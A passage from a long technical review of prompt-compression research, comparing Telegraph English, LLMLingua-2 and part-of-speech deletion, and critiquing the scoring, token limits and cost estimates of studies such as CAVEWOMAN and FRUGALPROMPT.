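| Main points | GPT-4o-mini | 99.1% | 95.7% | 94.6% | 95.4% |
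| Main points | GPT-4.1-nano | 98.0% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Details | GPT-4o | 99.6% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 94.4% |
| Details | GPT-4o-mini | 93.8% | 84.3% | 82.0% | 84.0% |

In four of the five rows, the estimated difference is less than half a point, and LLMLingua-2 is ahead in two of those. Telegraph English keeps a clear advantage, of about two points, only in GPT-4o's answers about details. The estimate probably understates LLMLingua-2's accuracy, because accuracy tends to rise more slowly as more text is kept. On the detail questions, GPT-4o-mini gained about 9 points when LLMLingua-2 kept 50% of the tokens instead of 33%, and only 12 more when given the full text.

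The paper's largest claimed advantage for Telegraph English, 11 points on detail questions, comes from an uneven comparison. LLMLingua-2 was set to 33%, which left the model little more than half as much text to read as Telegraph English did.

Telegraph English has one advantage in how it uses tokens. Its rewriter kept more of a dense text and less of a wordy one, whereas LLMLingua-2 cut every piece to the same proportion. Half of the pieces shrank to between 41% and 74% of their length, and a few short, dense ones grew, one by as much as 57%. This fits the aim of never dropping information, but it means a developer can't know in advance how much a document will shrink.

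The test in passo.uno's post has the same weakness. Its author had GPT-5.5 rewrite two documents, the invented manual and a page about Kubernetes, which is software for running programs across many computers. It produced one version of each in terse Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks) and another in labelled lines such as "RULE … IF … MUST". GPT-5.5 answered eight questions about each document and got full marks with every rewrite. When LLMLingua-2 shortened the documents instead, GPT-5.5 scored 3.75 out of 5 on the Kubernetes page and 3.5 on the manual. However, LLMLingua-2 removed 68 to 69% of the tokens, while the rewrites removed only 25 to 51%. GPT-5.5 also wrote the questions and graded the answers, as the author acknowledges.

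Telegraph English can merge two meanings too. In one legal document, a party had to act "no later than 30 calendar days after receipt of written notice". The rewriter turned this into DEADLINE=30D-AFTER-NOTICE, and GPT-4.1-nano could not answer whether the deadline was in calendar or business days. A deadline of 30 business days would presumably have produced the same line, so the ceiling argument applies here. The missing word, "calendar", is a content word that every part-of-speech filter would have kept. Arbuzov and colleagues attribute the error to the symbol vocabulary, not the rewriter, but the grammar's rule against losing information should have prevented the abbreviation.

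This was one of 187 questions (4.6% of the total) that GPT-4.1-nano got right with the original text and wrong with Telegraph English. Most of them depended on dates, units, conditions or relations between numbers.

Stronger compression makes rewriters lose conditions much more often. *KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,364 texts about fictional people and places, averaging 2,544 tokens. In each text, one fact holds only under a stated condition, and another paragraph makes clear that it is false otherwise. The researchers told the rewriting models to keep such qualifiers and showed them examples. Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters kept the condition in 85% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 84% and GPT-5.4-mini in 50%. These models cut the texts to about a twentieth of their length or less, far shorter than Telegraph English, so the figures don't predict its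 error rate. They show that the choice of rewriter matters a great deal, though, and Arbuzov and colleagues tried only o4-mini.

### Do models understand the symbols?

A symbol for "and" helps only if the model reads it as "and". Van Gassen (2026), in *Semantic Compression of LLM Instructions via Symbolic Metalanguages*, tested this on eight models with instructions such as ∈(mammal) ∩ ¬(bird), which means "choose the mammals that are not birds". The prompts didn't explain the symbols.

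The models rarely took the intersection sign ∩ to mean that both conditions apply. GPT-5.2 Chat did so in 21% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 in under 3%, and the other five models never did. Van Gassen suggests that mathematical texts use ∩ between sets, and that the models had not learned to use it between conditions. Results for the double arrow varied by model. Kimi K2, a very large model, treated it as "if … then" 98% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 34% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and the four small open models never did.

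Some of these scores may be too low. None of the eight models got credit for following the plain arrow →, though it seems unlikely that they all failed on such a common sign, and GPT-5.2 Chat often wrapped its answers in formatting that the scoring program couldn't read. The reported saving of 62 to 81% is also unreliable, because van Gassen counted space-separated pieces instead of tokens. Telegraph English uses ∧ instead of ∩ and mostly records facts, which may be easier to read than commands. Even so, anyone who replaces "and" with a symbol in an instruction should check that the model obeys it.

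Models can read much stranger text when another capable model has written it. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress documents into any form that another model could understand. The resulting text, called BabelTele, mixes several languages with emoji, arrows and logical signs. Its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, was 14 to 22 times that of the originals for base models. Students answered fewer questions correctly from it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed high. Text can therefore keep the distinctions a model needs without looking anything like English, while a fluent sentence like "customer has paid" may have lost the only distinction that mattered.

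How well BabelTele works depends on which model wrote it and which one reads it. On 214 questions about long stories and articles, a DeepSeek model scored 94% with the full texts, 90% with versions that GPT-5.4 or Claude had compressed, and 70% with versions by Kimi. On another set of documents, GPT-5.4 removed about 75% of the text and Gemini more than 95%. But the amount removed can't be the only cause of the differences in scores, because the DeepSeek model scored higher with Gemini's versions (83%) than with Kimi's.

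### What the rewriting costs

LLMLingua-2 needs only a small classifier, while Telegraph English must call a large language model for every piece of text and include the 430-line specification in each call.

Rewriting a 1,000-word text to 58.5% of its length shortens it from about 1,300 tokens to about 760, which saves 540 input tokens every time a model reads it. If the specification has ten tokens per line, or 4,300 in total, and an output token costs four times as much as an input token, the rewriting call costs as much as 4,300 + 1,300 + 4 × 760 = 8,640 input tokens. If input tokens cost the same for the model that later reads the text as for the rewriter, the rewriting pays for itself after 16 readings. If they cost five times as much for the reading model, four readings are enough.

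This leaves out the hidden reasoning that o4-mini produces before it answers. With six passes and a checklist, that could easily come to 2,000 tokens, which would nearly double the cost. But caching would make the repeated specification cheaper.

Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits text that models will read repeatedly rather than only once. They expect small models to benefit most, because these are worse at guessing missing relations. But small models are cheap to run, so the savings take longer to cover the cost of rewriting.

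Their cost example omits the call that rewrites the prompt. An agent starts with 2,000 tokens of context and writes five passages of 400 tokens, for a total of 4,000. They calculate that Telegraph English would reduce this to about 1,600 tokens if the agent also writes its notes in that notation, while LLMLingua-2 would leave about 3,300 because it shortens only the starting context. The 1,600 figure assumes that Telegraph English keeps 40% of the tokens. At the measured 58.5%, the total would be 2,340, and LLMLingua-2 at 50% would leave 3,000. Most of the remaining advantage comes from the agent writing more briefly, which doesn't require rewriting the prompt.

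## Accuracy on short questions with function words removed

The examples in the previous section show that deleting function words can destroy an instruction, but not how often this happens in ordinary questions. Chokshi's study of 1,242 prompts couldn't settle this because it never compared the answers with an answer key. *CAVEWOMAN*, published in June 2026 by independent researcher Morayo Danielle Adeyemi with Ryan Rossi and Franck Dernoncourt of Adobe Research, makes that comparison.

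The study tested eight models on 11,465 questions. In one half, the questions stayed intact and the models had to answer tersely. This section concerns the other half, in which a program shortened the questions at five levels of deletion, without restrictions on the answers. That half produced 458,600 answers.

| Question set | Questions | Average length in tokens | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 1,319 | 64 | a number |
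| BoolQ, questions about a short passage | 3,270 | 117 | yes or no |
| ARC-Easy, school science | 2,376 | 49 | one of four letters |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1,221 | 33 | one of five letters |
| MMLU-STEM, science and mathematics exams | 3,279 | 85 | one of four letters |

The four commercial models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other four, all small open models, were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, Google's Gemma-4-E4B, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason using output from the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

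### Five levels of deletion

Level 0 is the original question. At level 1, the spaCy tagger labels every word, and the filter drops all words with any of six Penn Treebank tags:

- DT, determiners: "a", "an" and "the", but also "this", "each", "every", "another" and "no"
- IN, prepositions and subordinating conjunctions: "of", "with", "per" and "than", but also "if", "because" and "unless"
- CC, coordinating conjunctions: "and", "or", "but"
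- RP, particles, such as "off" in "turn off"
- TO, the word "to"
- MD, modal verbs: "can", "must", "should"

About 80% of the tokens remain. Pronouns, auxiliaries such as "is" and "does", adjectives, question words and punctuation stay. "Not" also stays because it counts as an adverb, but "no" is removed, which turns "there are no apples left" into "there are apples left". The Penn guidelines also classify "plus", "minus" and "times" as conjunctions when they stand for arithmetic, so with a tagger that follows those guidelines, the filter would remove "times" from "5 times 3".

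Level 2 keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers, so it removes "not", "twice", "more" and "how many". The published list of verb tags also omits the tag for present-tense verbs after "I", "you", "we" and "they", perhaps by oversight, so "they sell 5" would become "5". Level 3 keeps only nouns and numbers, and level 4 keeps the first 15 words of level 3.

The project's web page illustrates the levels with a slightly shorter version of the problem about Janet's ducks. At level 1, the part about the eggs reads "bakes muffins four, sells rest farmers' market $2 egg". All the numbers are there, but without "with", "four" could be the number of muffins rather than the number of eggs used to make them. A model that reads it that way has no figure for the eggs used.

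### Scores at each level

On GSM8K, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 74.4% at level 1, so it missed about one problem in four instead of one in ten. GPT-5.4 lost 8 percentage points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 31. The last column shows each model's score on the full question when the prompt also specified how to answer.

| Model | Full question | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Full question, answer format specified |
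|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8% | 82.8% | 41.5% | 18.9% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 74.4% | 22.1% | 5.8% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.4% | 46.8% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 82.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65.1% | 42.2% | 7.7% | 2.2% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 41.9% | 20.7% | 6.2% | 2.5% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 41.2% | 25.5% | 9.9% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.1% | 13.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 21.5% |
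| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.4% | 24.6% | 14.9% | 6.8% | 95.1% |

Accuracy fell less at level 1 on yes/no questions about a passage. GPT-4o went from 81.5% to 74.1%, Haiku from 82.9% to 77.2% and Sonnet from 82.6% to 77.0%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B again dropped more, from 77.4% to 60.9%.

With only nouns, verbs and numbers left, accuracy fell sharply on both sets. GPT-4o solved 22.1% of the mathematics problems and answered 35.7% of the passage questions correctly. At level 3, the three commercial models scored between 5% and 7% on the passage questions.

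Those last figures can't measure understanding, because a program that always answered "yes" would get around half of a set of yes/no questions right. A model scores 6% only if the scoring program recognises almost none of its answers as a yes or a no. Several features of the design produce scores like this.

### Answers the scoring program could not find

For both the shortened questions and the full questions they were compared with, the model got only a neutral instruction to answer "accurately and completely". It wasn't told to end with a number on its own line or to give a letter. The scoring program looked for the answer in the model's response and marked the question wrong if it found none.

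The baseline in the other half of the study used the same full questions, but its prompt asked the model to reason step by step and finish with a line that begins "Answer:". Sonnet's score on GSM8K rose from 36.2% to 97.1%, and Haiku's from 22.4% to 95.1%. The request to reason step by step may have helped a little, but a model that solves 97% of these problems can still solve most of them without being asked to show its work, so the scoring program was evidently missing or misreading most of the correct answers.

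On CommonsenseQA, the program found an answer in only 3.7% of Sonnet's replies to the full questions. Sonnet's official score was 1.0%, compared with 88.2% when the prompt specified the format. On MMLU-STEM, GPT-4o scored 32.1% with the neutral prompt and 71.2% when the prompt specified the format.

Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt audited how often the program failed to find an answer in a model's reply. For full questions, it failed on more than 5% of replies in 45 of the 80 combinations of model, question set and study half. The accuracy tables flag only a minority of those combinations, so a reader who relies on the flags alone will trust many scores that the audit gives reason to doubt. The project page also describes a second audit with a more relaxed rule, but the published accuracies are based on the strict rule.

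This explains why both Claude models did slightly better on GSM8K with function words removed from the questions, the oddest result in the table. Sonnet gained 5 points, or about 66 problems. The shorter questions presumably changed how it laid out its answers, so the program recognised a few more of them.

The paper's ranking of models by robustness has the same weakness. It divides a model's accuracy when writing tersely by its accuracy when reading a shortened question, and Gemma-4-E4B ranks first with a ratio of 3.7. Under the neutral prompt, Gemma scored only 4 to 6% on all three multiple-choice sets, even with the full question. Those scores lower the average in the denominator, so the ratio may overstate Gemma's robustness.

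### A shrinking limit on the answer

The researchers also limited how many tokens a model could write, and lowered the limit as they deleted more of the question. The limit was 400 tokens for the full question, 300 at level 1, 200 at level 2, 150 at level 3 and 20 at level 4. Without a format to follow, models tend to explain first and conclude at the end, so an answer cut off at the limit is usually missing its conclusion.

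Shortening the questions didn't shorten the answers at first. On CommonsenseQA, Haiku's answers averaged 170 tokens for the full question and 192 at level 1. At level 2 they averaged 181 with a limit of 200, so many must have hit the limit. At level 3 they averaged 147 with a limit of 150, so nearly all of them did. Across all models and question sets, answers at level 4 averaged 19.8 tokens with a limit of 20. The near-zero scores at that level are therefore a result of the limit and don't show how well the models understood the 15 words.

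For models that write out their reasoning before the visible answer, the limit covers both together. The paper says this of the DeepSeek model, and the shared limit probably also lowered the score of Qwen3.5-9B, which solved only 31.1% of the full GSM8K problems. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.9% for the same model on the same test.

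The researchers checked how often answers hit the limit of 300 only in the half of the study where the models had to be terse. In that half, 0.9% of GPT-4o's answers and 7.3% of Haiku's hit the limit. They did not check this in the half with shortened questions, where answers could run long. Running the full questions with a limit of 300, or the shortened ones with 400, would have separated the effect of the limit from the effect of the missing words.

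### Whether the letter "A" survives

In multiple-choice questions, the filter processes option labels such as "A:" and "B:" with the rest of the text. When LLMLingua-2 deleted these labels, scores fell below chance. The paper says its own filter keeps them "by construction", but a filter based on part of speech can't guarantee this.

"A" is also the most common spelling of the indefinite article, which is tagged DT and dropped at level 1. The Penn scheme has a separate tag, LS, for letters and numbers that mark items in a list. If spaCy tags the label "A" as LS or as a noun, level 1 keeps it. If spaCy tags it as an article, the first option loses its letter and the other options keep theirs. The outcome depends on how spaCy tags a single letter before a colon, and the researchers used its small English model, the fastest and least accurate of the standard ones. Level 2 keeps only nouns, verbs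 and numbers, so it drops any label tagged LS.

The scores are consistent with some damage to the option labels but don't prove it. At level 1, GPT-5.4 lost 34 points on ARC-Easy, from 90.5% to 56.1%, but only 8 on GSM8K, which has no options. A missing "A" label can't explain the whole drop. If the correct letters are evenly spread, about a quarter of the answers are "A", so getting all of those wrong would lower the score by only about 23 points. The rest may come from replies that name the right option in words without giving its letter, which would be wrong under the strict rule. Repeating the experiment with only the question filtered would avoid the problem.

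### Comparisons that hold up

Comparing a full question with a shortened one is useful only if the score for the full question is reliable. One test is whether that score is close to the model's score when the prompt specifies the format. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B pass this test on GSM8K, with gaps of 2 to 6 points. GPT-4o, both Claude models and Qwen2.5-VL-7B pass it on the passage questions, with gaps of 2 to 7 points. Gemma's gaps are 9 and 12 points, so its results are less certain. Most of the multiple-choice results fail the test, and the doubt about labels applies even to GPT-5.4's results on ARC-Easy, where the gap is 9 points.

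Level 1 lowered the accuracy of the models that pass by more than sampling error could explain. One percentage point on GSM8K is about 13 problems, and GPT-4o lost about 200. Part of each loss may still come from the lower limit on the answer, but the order of the models is probably right, since all of them had the same limit. GPT-5.4 lost a net 9% of the problems it had solved with the full prompt, GPT-4o 17% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 40%.

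Accuracy certainly falls at level 2 and beyond, because a problem without "twice", "half as many" and "how much" often has no unique solution. But the published size of the fall is unreliable, because it combines errors caused by lost information with errors caused by answers that stopped too early.

The part-of-speech filter also seems to be a crude way to remove 20% of the tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 66% of the GSM8K problems when LLMLingua-2 kept 80% of the tokens, compared with 46.8% at level 1 of the filter. The paper calls these results comparable, although they are 19 points apart.

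### Other tests on school mathematics

*Cmprsr* (Zakazov, Sharipov and colleagues, 2025) shortened GSM8K problems with LLMLingua-2 and with models that rewrite the text. When LLMLingua-2 deleted half of the tokens, the answering model got 54% of the problems right, compared with the 20 to 35% that *CAVEWOMAN* found for the same tool at the same setting. The answering models may differ, but the limit on answers and the strict scoring in *CAVEWOMAN* may also have lowered its figures.

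GPT-4.1-mini was asked to rewrite the problems at 30% of their length but kept 50%, the same share as LLMLingua-2. The answering model then got 83% right, 29 percentage points more than with deletion. Half the tokens are evidently enough to state most of these problems if the rewriter can choose new words. Some of the gain may come from the rewriting model doing part of the arithmetic.

*CAVEWOMAN*'s pattern of losses also appears in LLaDA, a diffusion model that starts from a blank answer and fills in its tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *Prompt Compression in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) tested LLaDA on GSM8K problems and found that its accuracy fell from 52.0% to 25.6% after LLMLingua-2 shortened them. LLaDA solved 24.4% of the problems in both forms, 27.6% only in the original form, and 1.2% only in the shortened form.

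The problems still solved after shortening were the simplest ones. Those that failed only after shortening were about as long, so the paper attributes the failures to lost relations between the quantities, not to length. This explanation fits the removal of words like "from" and "by". "The price rose from $4 to $6" and "The price rose by $4 to $6" both shrink to "price rose $4 $6", though the old price was $4 in the first and $2 in the second.

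### Why short questions leave little to spare

In a 64-token problem, each fact usually appears once and is needed. If "by" disappears from the sentence about the price, no later sentence repeats the lost information. The model also has no conversation or document from which to guess what the writer meant, and in mathematics it can't fall back on general knowledge to find, for example, how many eggs Janet's ducks lay.

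Jiang, Lei and colleagues tested how much a model's accuracy can depend on one word. They removed each word of a problem in turn and recorded how much the removal changed the probability of the model's answer. They then let the model read the whole problem, erased its stored vectors for the most influential word, and had it answer again. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 44.2% for Qwen-3.5-4B and from 86.5% to 67.9% for Gemma-3-12B. Erasing a random word instead changed the scores by only 1 to 2 points. The researchers suspect that the most influential word was often a number.

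All but a few words in a short problem are therefore dispensable, and some function words even seem to reduce accuracy. Erasing the most influential word among those the model labeled irrelevant, usually a connective, pronoun, determiner or negation, raised accuracy on GSM8K by 1 to 9 points. The method doesn't save money, because finding that word requires access to the model's internal vectors and at least two passes over each problem.

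Deleting words lowers accuracy less on long texts, at least when they are repetitive. In Zakazov and colleagues' tests with LLMLingua-2, keeping about 30% of the tokens instead of about half lowered the score on GSM8K from 54% to 13%, but on questions about council meetings only from 41% to 33%. A question about a meeting needs one or two facts from thousands of words, and people in meetings say things more than once. The contrast is probably too strong, because LLMLingua-2 was trained on transcripts of such meetings.

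Other evidence suggests the opposite. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* found that removing the same word did more harm in long texts, and suggests that readers of long texts need such words to keep track of the structure. Razzhigaev and colleagues also measured losses on long texts that were about as large as those on short exam questions, or larger, but most of each long text was irrelevant, so each useful fact still appeared only once. Repetition protects a text from these losses, so a long text without it is no better protected than a short question, and the model has to search more text to find the answer.

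The passage may have helped, but the smaller losses on the passage questions in *CAVEWOMAN* don't show that it did. Guessing gets about half of these questions right, so a model has less accuracy to lose. At level 1, GPT-4o lost 23% of its advantage over guessing on these questions, more than the 17% of its score that it lost on GSM8K.

### Newer models

It isn't entirely clear which models *CAVEWOMAN* tested. Its list of versions gives the endpoint for "GPT-5.4" as gpt-5-2025-08-07, which is the identifier of the original GPT-5, and the listed price matches the one Zakazov and colleagues give for GPT-5. The identifier for "Sonnet 4.6" ends in the release date of Sonnet 4.5. These may be mistakes in the table, but if the identifiers are correct, the strongest models in the study were already most of a year old when it appeared.

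The November 2026 study by Jiang, Lei and colleagues comes closest to repeating the test, though with the older Qwen-3.5 and Gemma-3 families. As a baseline for their own method, they erased the stored vectors for every word on a fixed list of prepositions and common connectives. The effects on GSM8K were small and mixed:

| Model | Full prompt | Listed words erased |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 72.3% | 75.8% |
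| Qwen-3.5-9B | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 91.6% | 86.8% |

This erasure is much milder than deletion because the model has already processed the words, and the vectors for later words may include what "by" or "from" contributed. The empty positions also stay in place, and Yang and colleagues found that small models do worse when a function word disappears altogether than when it leaves a gap. Surprisingly, only the largest of the four models got clearly worse, contrary to the pattern in *CAVEWOMAN*.

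Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested more recent models on pairs of short sentences and saw nothing like the collapse at level 2, even when they kept only the nouns and verbs. The models chose among three fixed labels, so the expected kind of answer was presumably clear, and judging two sentences doesn't require the exact relations between quantities that a mathematics problem does. A fair test of a current model on shortened arithmetic would keep the answer format in the prompt and set the same limit on the answer at every level.

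## Accuracy on longer prompts and other tasks

If repetition helps preserve a text's meaning when words are deleted, a film review or a long report should be able to lose more of its words than a school mathematics problem. The evidence supports this for some tasks, but most of it comes from tools that delete tokens of any kind, including nouns and numbers, and little of it tests the effect of deleting function words alone.

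### Half of a long document

*An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* makes the widest comparison. It ran six tools on 13 datasets and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku answer from the shortened prompts. The tools were Selective Context, LLMLingua, LLMLingua-2, LongLLMLingua, SCRL and KiS. LongLLMLingua uses the user's question to decide what to keep and moves the documents into a better order. SCRL and KiS were trained by trial and error to shorten sentences. KiS rewrites the text, while the other five delete tokens of any kind. The study also deleted words at random as a control.

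The table shows some of the scores, out of 100 and averaged over the three models, with about half the tokens removed. The last four columns are tasks from LongBench, the collection of long-document tests.

| Prompt | GSM8K | One document | Several documents | Tasks taught by examples | Synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 33.7 | 14.9 | 9.5 | 33.4 | 17.4 |
| Random deletion | 3.0 | 14.6 | 10.8 | 35.6 | 19.2 |
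| LLMLingua | 29.7 | 28.6 | 31.9 | 62.0 | 12.8 |
| LongLLMLingua | 21.8 | 30.1 | 33.4 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 22.0 | 22.3 | 31.2 | 63.2 | 21.0 |

Random deletion severely reduced accuracy on the mathematics problems but barely changed the long-document scores. Most of the tools raised those scores, in some cases doubling or tripling them. The researchers conclude that moderate compression can help with long texts because it removes detail that makes the relevant facts harder to find.

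That may be part of the explanation, but the scores for the full prompts are suspiciously low. GPT-3.5 alone averaged 44 on LongBench in Pan and colleagues' tests. Shortening a document can't add information, so if the score triples, something other than missing information must have lowered the score for the full prompt. The full text may have been too long for the models to read. Kummer and colleagues had this problem when they used LLMLingua-2 to cut LongBench prompts from about 10,300 tokens to 3,000. On several sets of questions that draw on more than one document, their models had seen only part of the original, so the comparison favoured the short version. They found compression most useful when the full prompt was too long for the model.

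The three other short tests in the empirical study provide little evidence about grammar. They were logic and judgement questions with two possible answers, and on two of them the models scored 52% and 56% with the full prompt, barely better than guessing.

### Answers with invented facts

The researchers also found a kind of damage that the accuracy scores don't measure. They read 120 answers for each type of task and marked the statements that the model had made up.

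| Prompt | Short questions: answers with an invention | Short questions: invented statements | Long documents: answers with an invention | Long documents: invented statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 18% | 4% | 33% | 8% |
| Random deletion | 53% | 31% | 65% | 48% |
| LLMLingua | 20% | 13% | 31% | 15% |
| LongLLMLingua | 23% | 13% | 24% | 12% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 24% | 14% | 27% | 14% |

Random deletion barely changed the long-document scores but doubled the share of answers that contained made-up information. A model can evidently get a similar score while making up much of what surrounds the answer.

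The paper says that every tool increased invention. For long documents this is true only of the share of invented statements, which rose from 8% with the full text to 12% after LongLLMLingua had shortened it. The share of answers containing an invention fell from 33% to 24%, but that is a difference of only about 11 answers out of 120, so it could be chance. In the answers that did contain an invention, about a quarter of the statements were invented with the full text and about half with LongLLMLingua.

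The researchers blame most of the invented details on incomplete sentences, which models fill in with guesses. In one of their examples, Claire warns her brother Daniel not to log on to her old computer, because it will crash if they both use it at once. Their mother later talks to a repairman. The shortened version drops Daniel's name from the warning and "If" from the sentence about the crash. Given this version, GPT-3.5 ended its answer by advising the children to follow "their mother's instructions", although she had given none.

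### Removing one word at a time

The same paper has the only test in this group that comes close to isolating function words. The researchers listed the ten words that the six tools omitted most often. They deleted every instance of one listed word from 500 questions with short texts and 500 with long ones, and compared the score with that for the full prompt.

Deleting "a" lowered the scores, while deleting "the" hardly did. This surprised the researchers, because a noun's ending already shows whether it is singular or plural. They suggest that models use the vectors of such empty words as scratch space, as image models do with patches of blank background. Razzhigaev and colleagues' finding that articles store information about the earlier text is consistent with this, but deleting all the articles lowered their models' scores by at most 3.4 points, so the effect can't be large in general.

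A simpler explanation is that "a" sometimes carries meaning. "A few customers complained" means that some did, while "few customers complained" means that hardly any did. In "two tablets a day" and "$2 a dozen", "a" means "per". "The" seldom affects meaning in these ways, so a program designed to avoid such errors could delete "the" everywhere and keep "a" before "few" and "little" and after amounts.

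Deleting a word did more harm in long texts, yet scores were higher after the tools had removed half of a long document. Both results are possible because a tool can make most of its cuts in irrelevant passages, while deleting one word everywhere also damages the few sentences that contain the answer.

### A fifth of the tokens

*FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) shortens a prompt in three steps using attribution, which measures how much each token contributed to a model's decision.

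1. A small model with 110 million parameters, trained for the task at hand, reads the text one sentence at a time. For film reviews, the task is to decide whether the review is favourable.
2. A program traces that decision back to the tokens. One version, GlobEnc, estimates how much each token's vector feeds into the others in every layer and combines the layers. The other, DecompX, keeps each token's contribution separate all the way to the final decision.
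3. The program keeps the highest-scoring tokens, up to a percentage the user sets, in their original order.

Raiyan and colleagues illustrate this with "The movie was good, and I liked it very much", which is 11 tokens including the comma. Keeping 35% leaves four: "movie good liked much". The method often removes function words, but it can remove any token with a low score.

The tests covered 1,000 examples each of four tasks: judging film reviews, summarizing news, answering common-sense questions about short stories, and solving GSM8K math problems. Five models answered the prompts, ranging from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to OpenAI's o3-mini. When GlobEnc removed 20% of the tokens, accuracy fell by less than a point on film reviews for every model, by 0.1 to 2.6 points on the common-sense questions, and by 24 to 29 points on GSM8K. Most summaries got slightly worse, but GPT-3.5's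 scores on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, fell by 38%.

The GSM8K losses depended heavily on which tokens were removed. The table shows o3-mini's results after different methods each removed 20% of the tokens. The review scores are F1 scores, which are close to accuracy here.

| Tokens removed | Film reviews | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% |
| Chosen by LLMLingua-2 | 97% | 92% |
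| Lowest-scoring, DecompX | 84% | 85% |
| Chosen by Selective Context | 93% | 83% |
| Lowest-scoring, GlobEnc | 96% | 72% |
| Random | 94–95% | 37–38% |
| Highest-scoring, either version | 85–91% | 4–5% |

On film reviews, random deletion did nearly as well as the best tools, because reviewers repeat their opinions and almost any four fifths of the words will reveal the verdict. On mathematics problems, the choice of which tokens to delete made the difference between solving nearly all of them and solving almost none. Whether a 20% reduction is safe therefore depends on the task and on which tokens are deleted.

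At 50%, accuracy on reviews was still 92 to 94% with GlobEnc. With LLMLingua-2 it fell to 64% for both Llama models, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. LLMLingua-2 did better on GSM8K, where the models solved 28 to 53% of the problems with it and 15 to 33% with GlobEnc.

Raiyan and colleagues explain the contrast between tasks with an upper limit on the harm. Suppose a program deletes *q* tokens with scores s₁ to s_q. Under their assumptions,

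harm ≤ C × (s₁ + … + s_q) + γ × q(q − 1) / 2

The first part adds up the deleted tokens' individual scores, and C converts the total into lost accuracy. The second part covers pairs of tokens that matter more together than separately, such as "twice" and "half" in a problem where the model could infer either word from the other. There are q(q − 1)/2 pairs among *q* tokens, and γ is the most that any pair can add. Deleting 20 tokens gives 190 pairs and deleting 40 gives 780, so doubling the number of deleted tokens roughly quadruples this part. γ would be close to zero in a film review but may be large in a mathematics problem.

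The formula describes the pattern well, but it doesn't predict where accuracy will break down, because the researchers never estimated C or γ. They also assume that a small model's scores show which words a much larger model needs.

Prior knowledge may explain some of the good results. With the highest-scoring fifth of the tokens removed, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking still answered 76 to 81% of the common-sense questions correctly, compared with 88% when it had the full text. Raiyan and colleagues suspect that models had seen the test questions in training, but they acknowledge that general knowledge or clues in the answer options could also explain the results.

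### How much of a worked example a model needs

Developers often put a worked example in a prompt to show the model what to do. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) looked for the smallest part of such an example that still gets the right output from the model. They deleted characters of any kind, including labels, symbols and whole lines.

Their method, delta debugging, comes from software testing, where programmers use it to find the smallest input that still makes a program crash. It splits the example into pieces, deletes one, and runs the model again. If the output matches the one from the full example, the piece stays deleted. Otherwise the method restores the piece and tries another. When it can't delete any piece of that size, it tries smaller ones, and it stops when removing any remaining piece would change the output.

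The task was to turn two successive requests for a Python function into numbered constraints and a logical formula. The example was 1,749 characters long. The researchers ran six open models at two temperature settings, and the table gives the average of the two runs.

| Model | Parameters | Characters removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 51.7% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 68.2% |
| Mistral Small | 24 billion | 44.1% |
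| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 63.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 85.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 79.1% |

The average was 65.3%, and the highest figure was 87.3%, for Llama 3.3. The two largest models needed the least text, which fits the idea that a larger model can infer more from a fragment. On average, the program could remove another 4.3% of the example for each additional 10 billion parameters. But size explains only about half of the variation. Gemma needed much less of the example than the similar-sized Llama 3.1, while Mistral Small needed more than Llama 3.1 despite having three times as many parameters.

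The researchers also report that a model's "family" explains 91% of the variation, but they put each of the six models in its own family, even the two Llamas. The 91% therefore shows only that two runs of the same model gave similar results. It can't separate the effects of design or training from the effect of size.

These results don't show that large models need less grammar, because the researchers counted deletions by part of the template, not by part of speech. The program removed 73% of the notes about how the two requests related to each other, 46% of the text of the constraints and 43% of labels such as "P1". Llama 3.3 still worked with about 29 tokens, so most of the nouns and verbs were removed too. The example mainly showed the format of the answer, which a few labels and symbols can do without complete sentences.

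"Preserved" here also means only that the output stayed the same on two test inputs. The program accepted any deletion that met this condition, so some of the 65.3% it deleted might have mattered for a third input. At temperature 0, four of the six models reproduced the original output in all ten repeat runs.

An example shortened for one model can be useless to another. The researchers gave each shortened example to the five other models. The version made for Gemma, about 90 tokens long, averaged 97% accuracy on the other models at temperature 0. The 29-token version made for Llama 3.3 averaged about 49%, and no other model produced a valid answer from the version made for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. A developer who fits a shortened prompt this closely to one model would have to repeat the work whenever the provider replaced that model.

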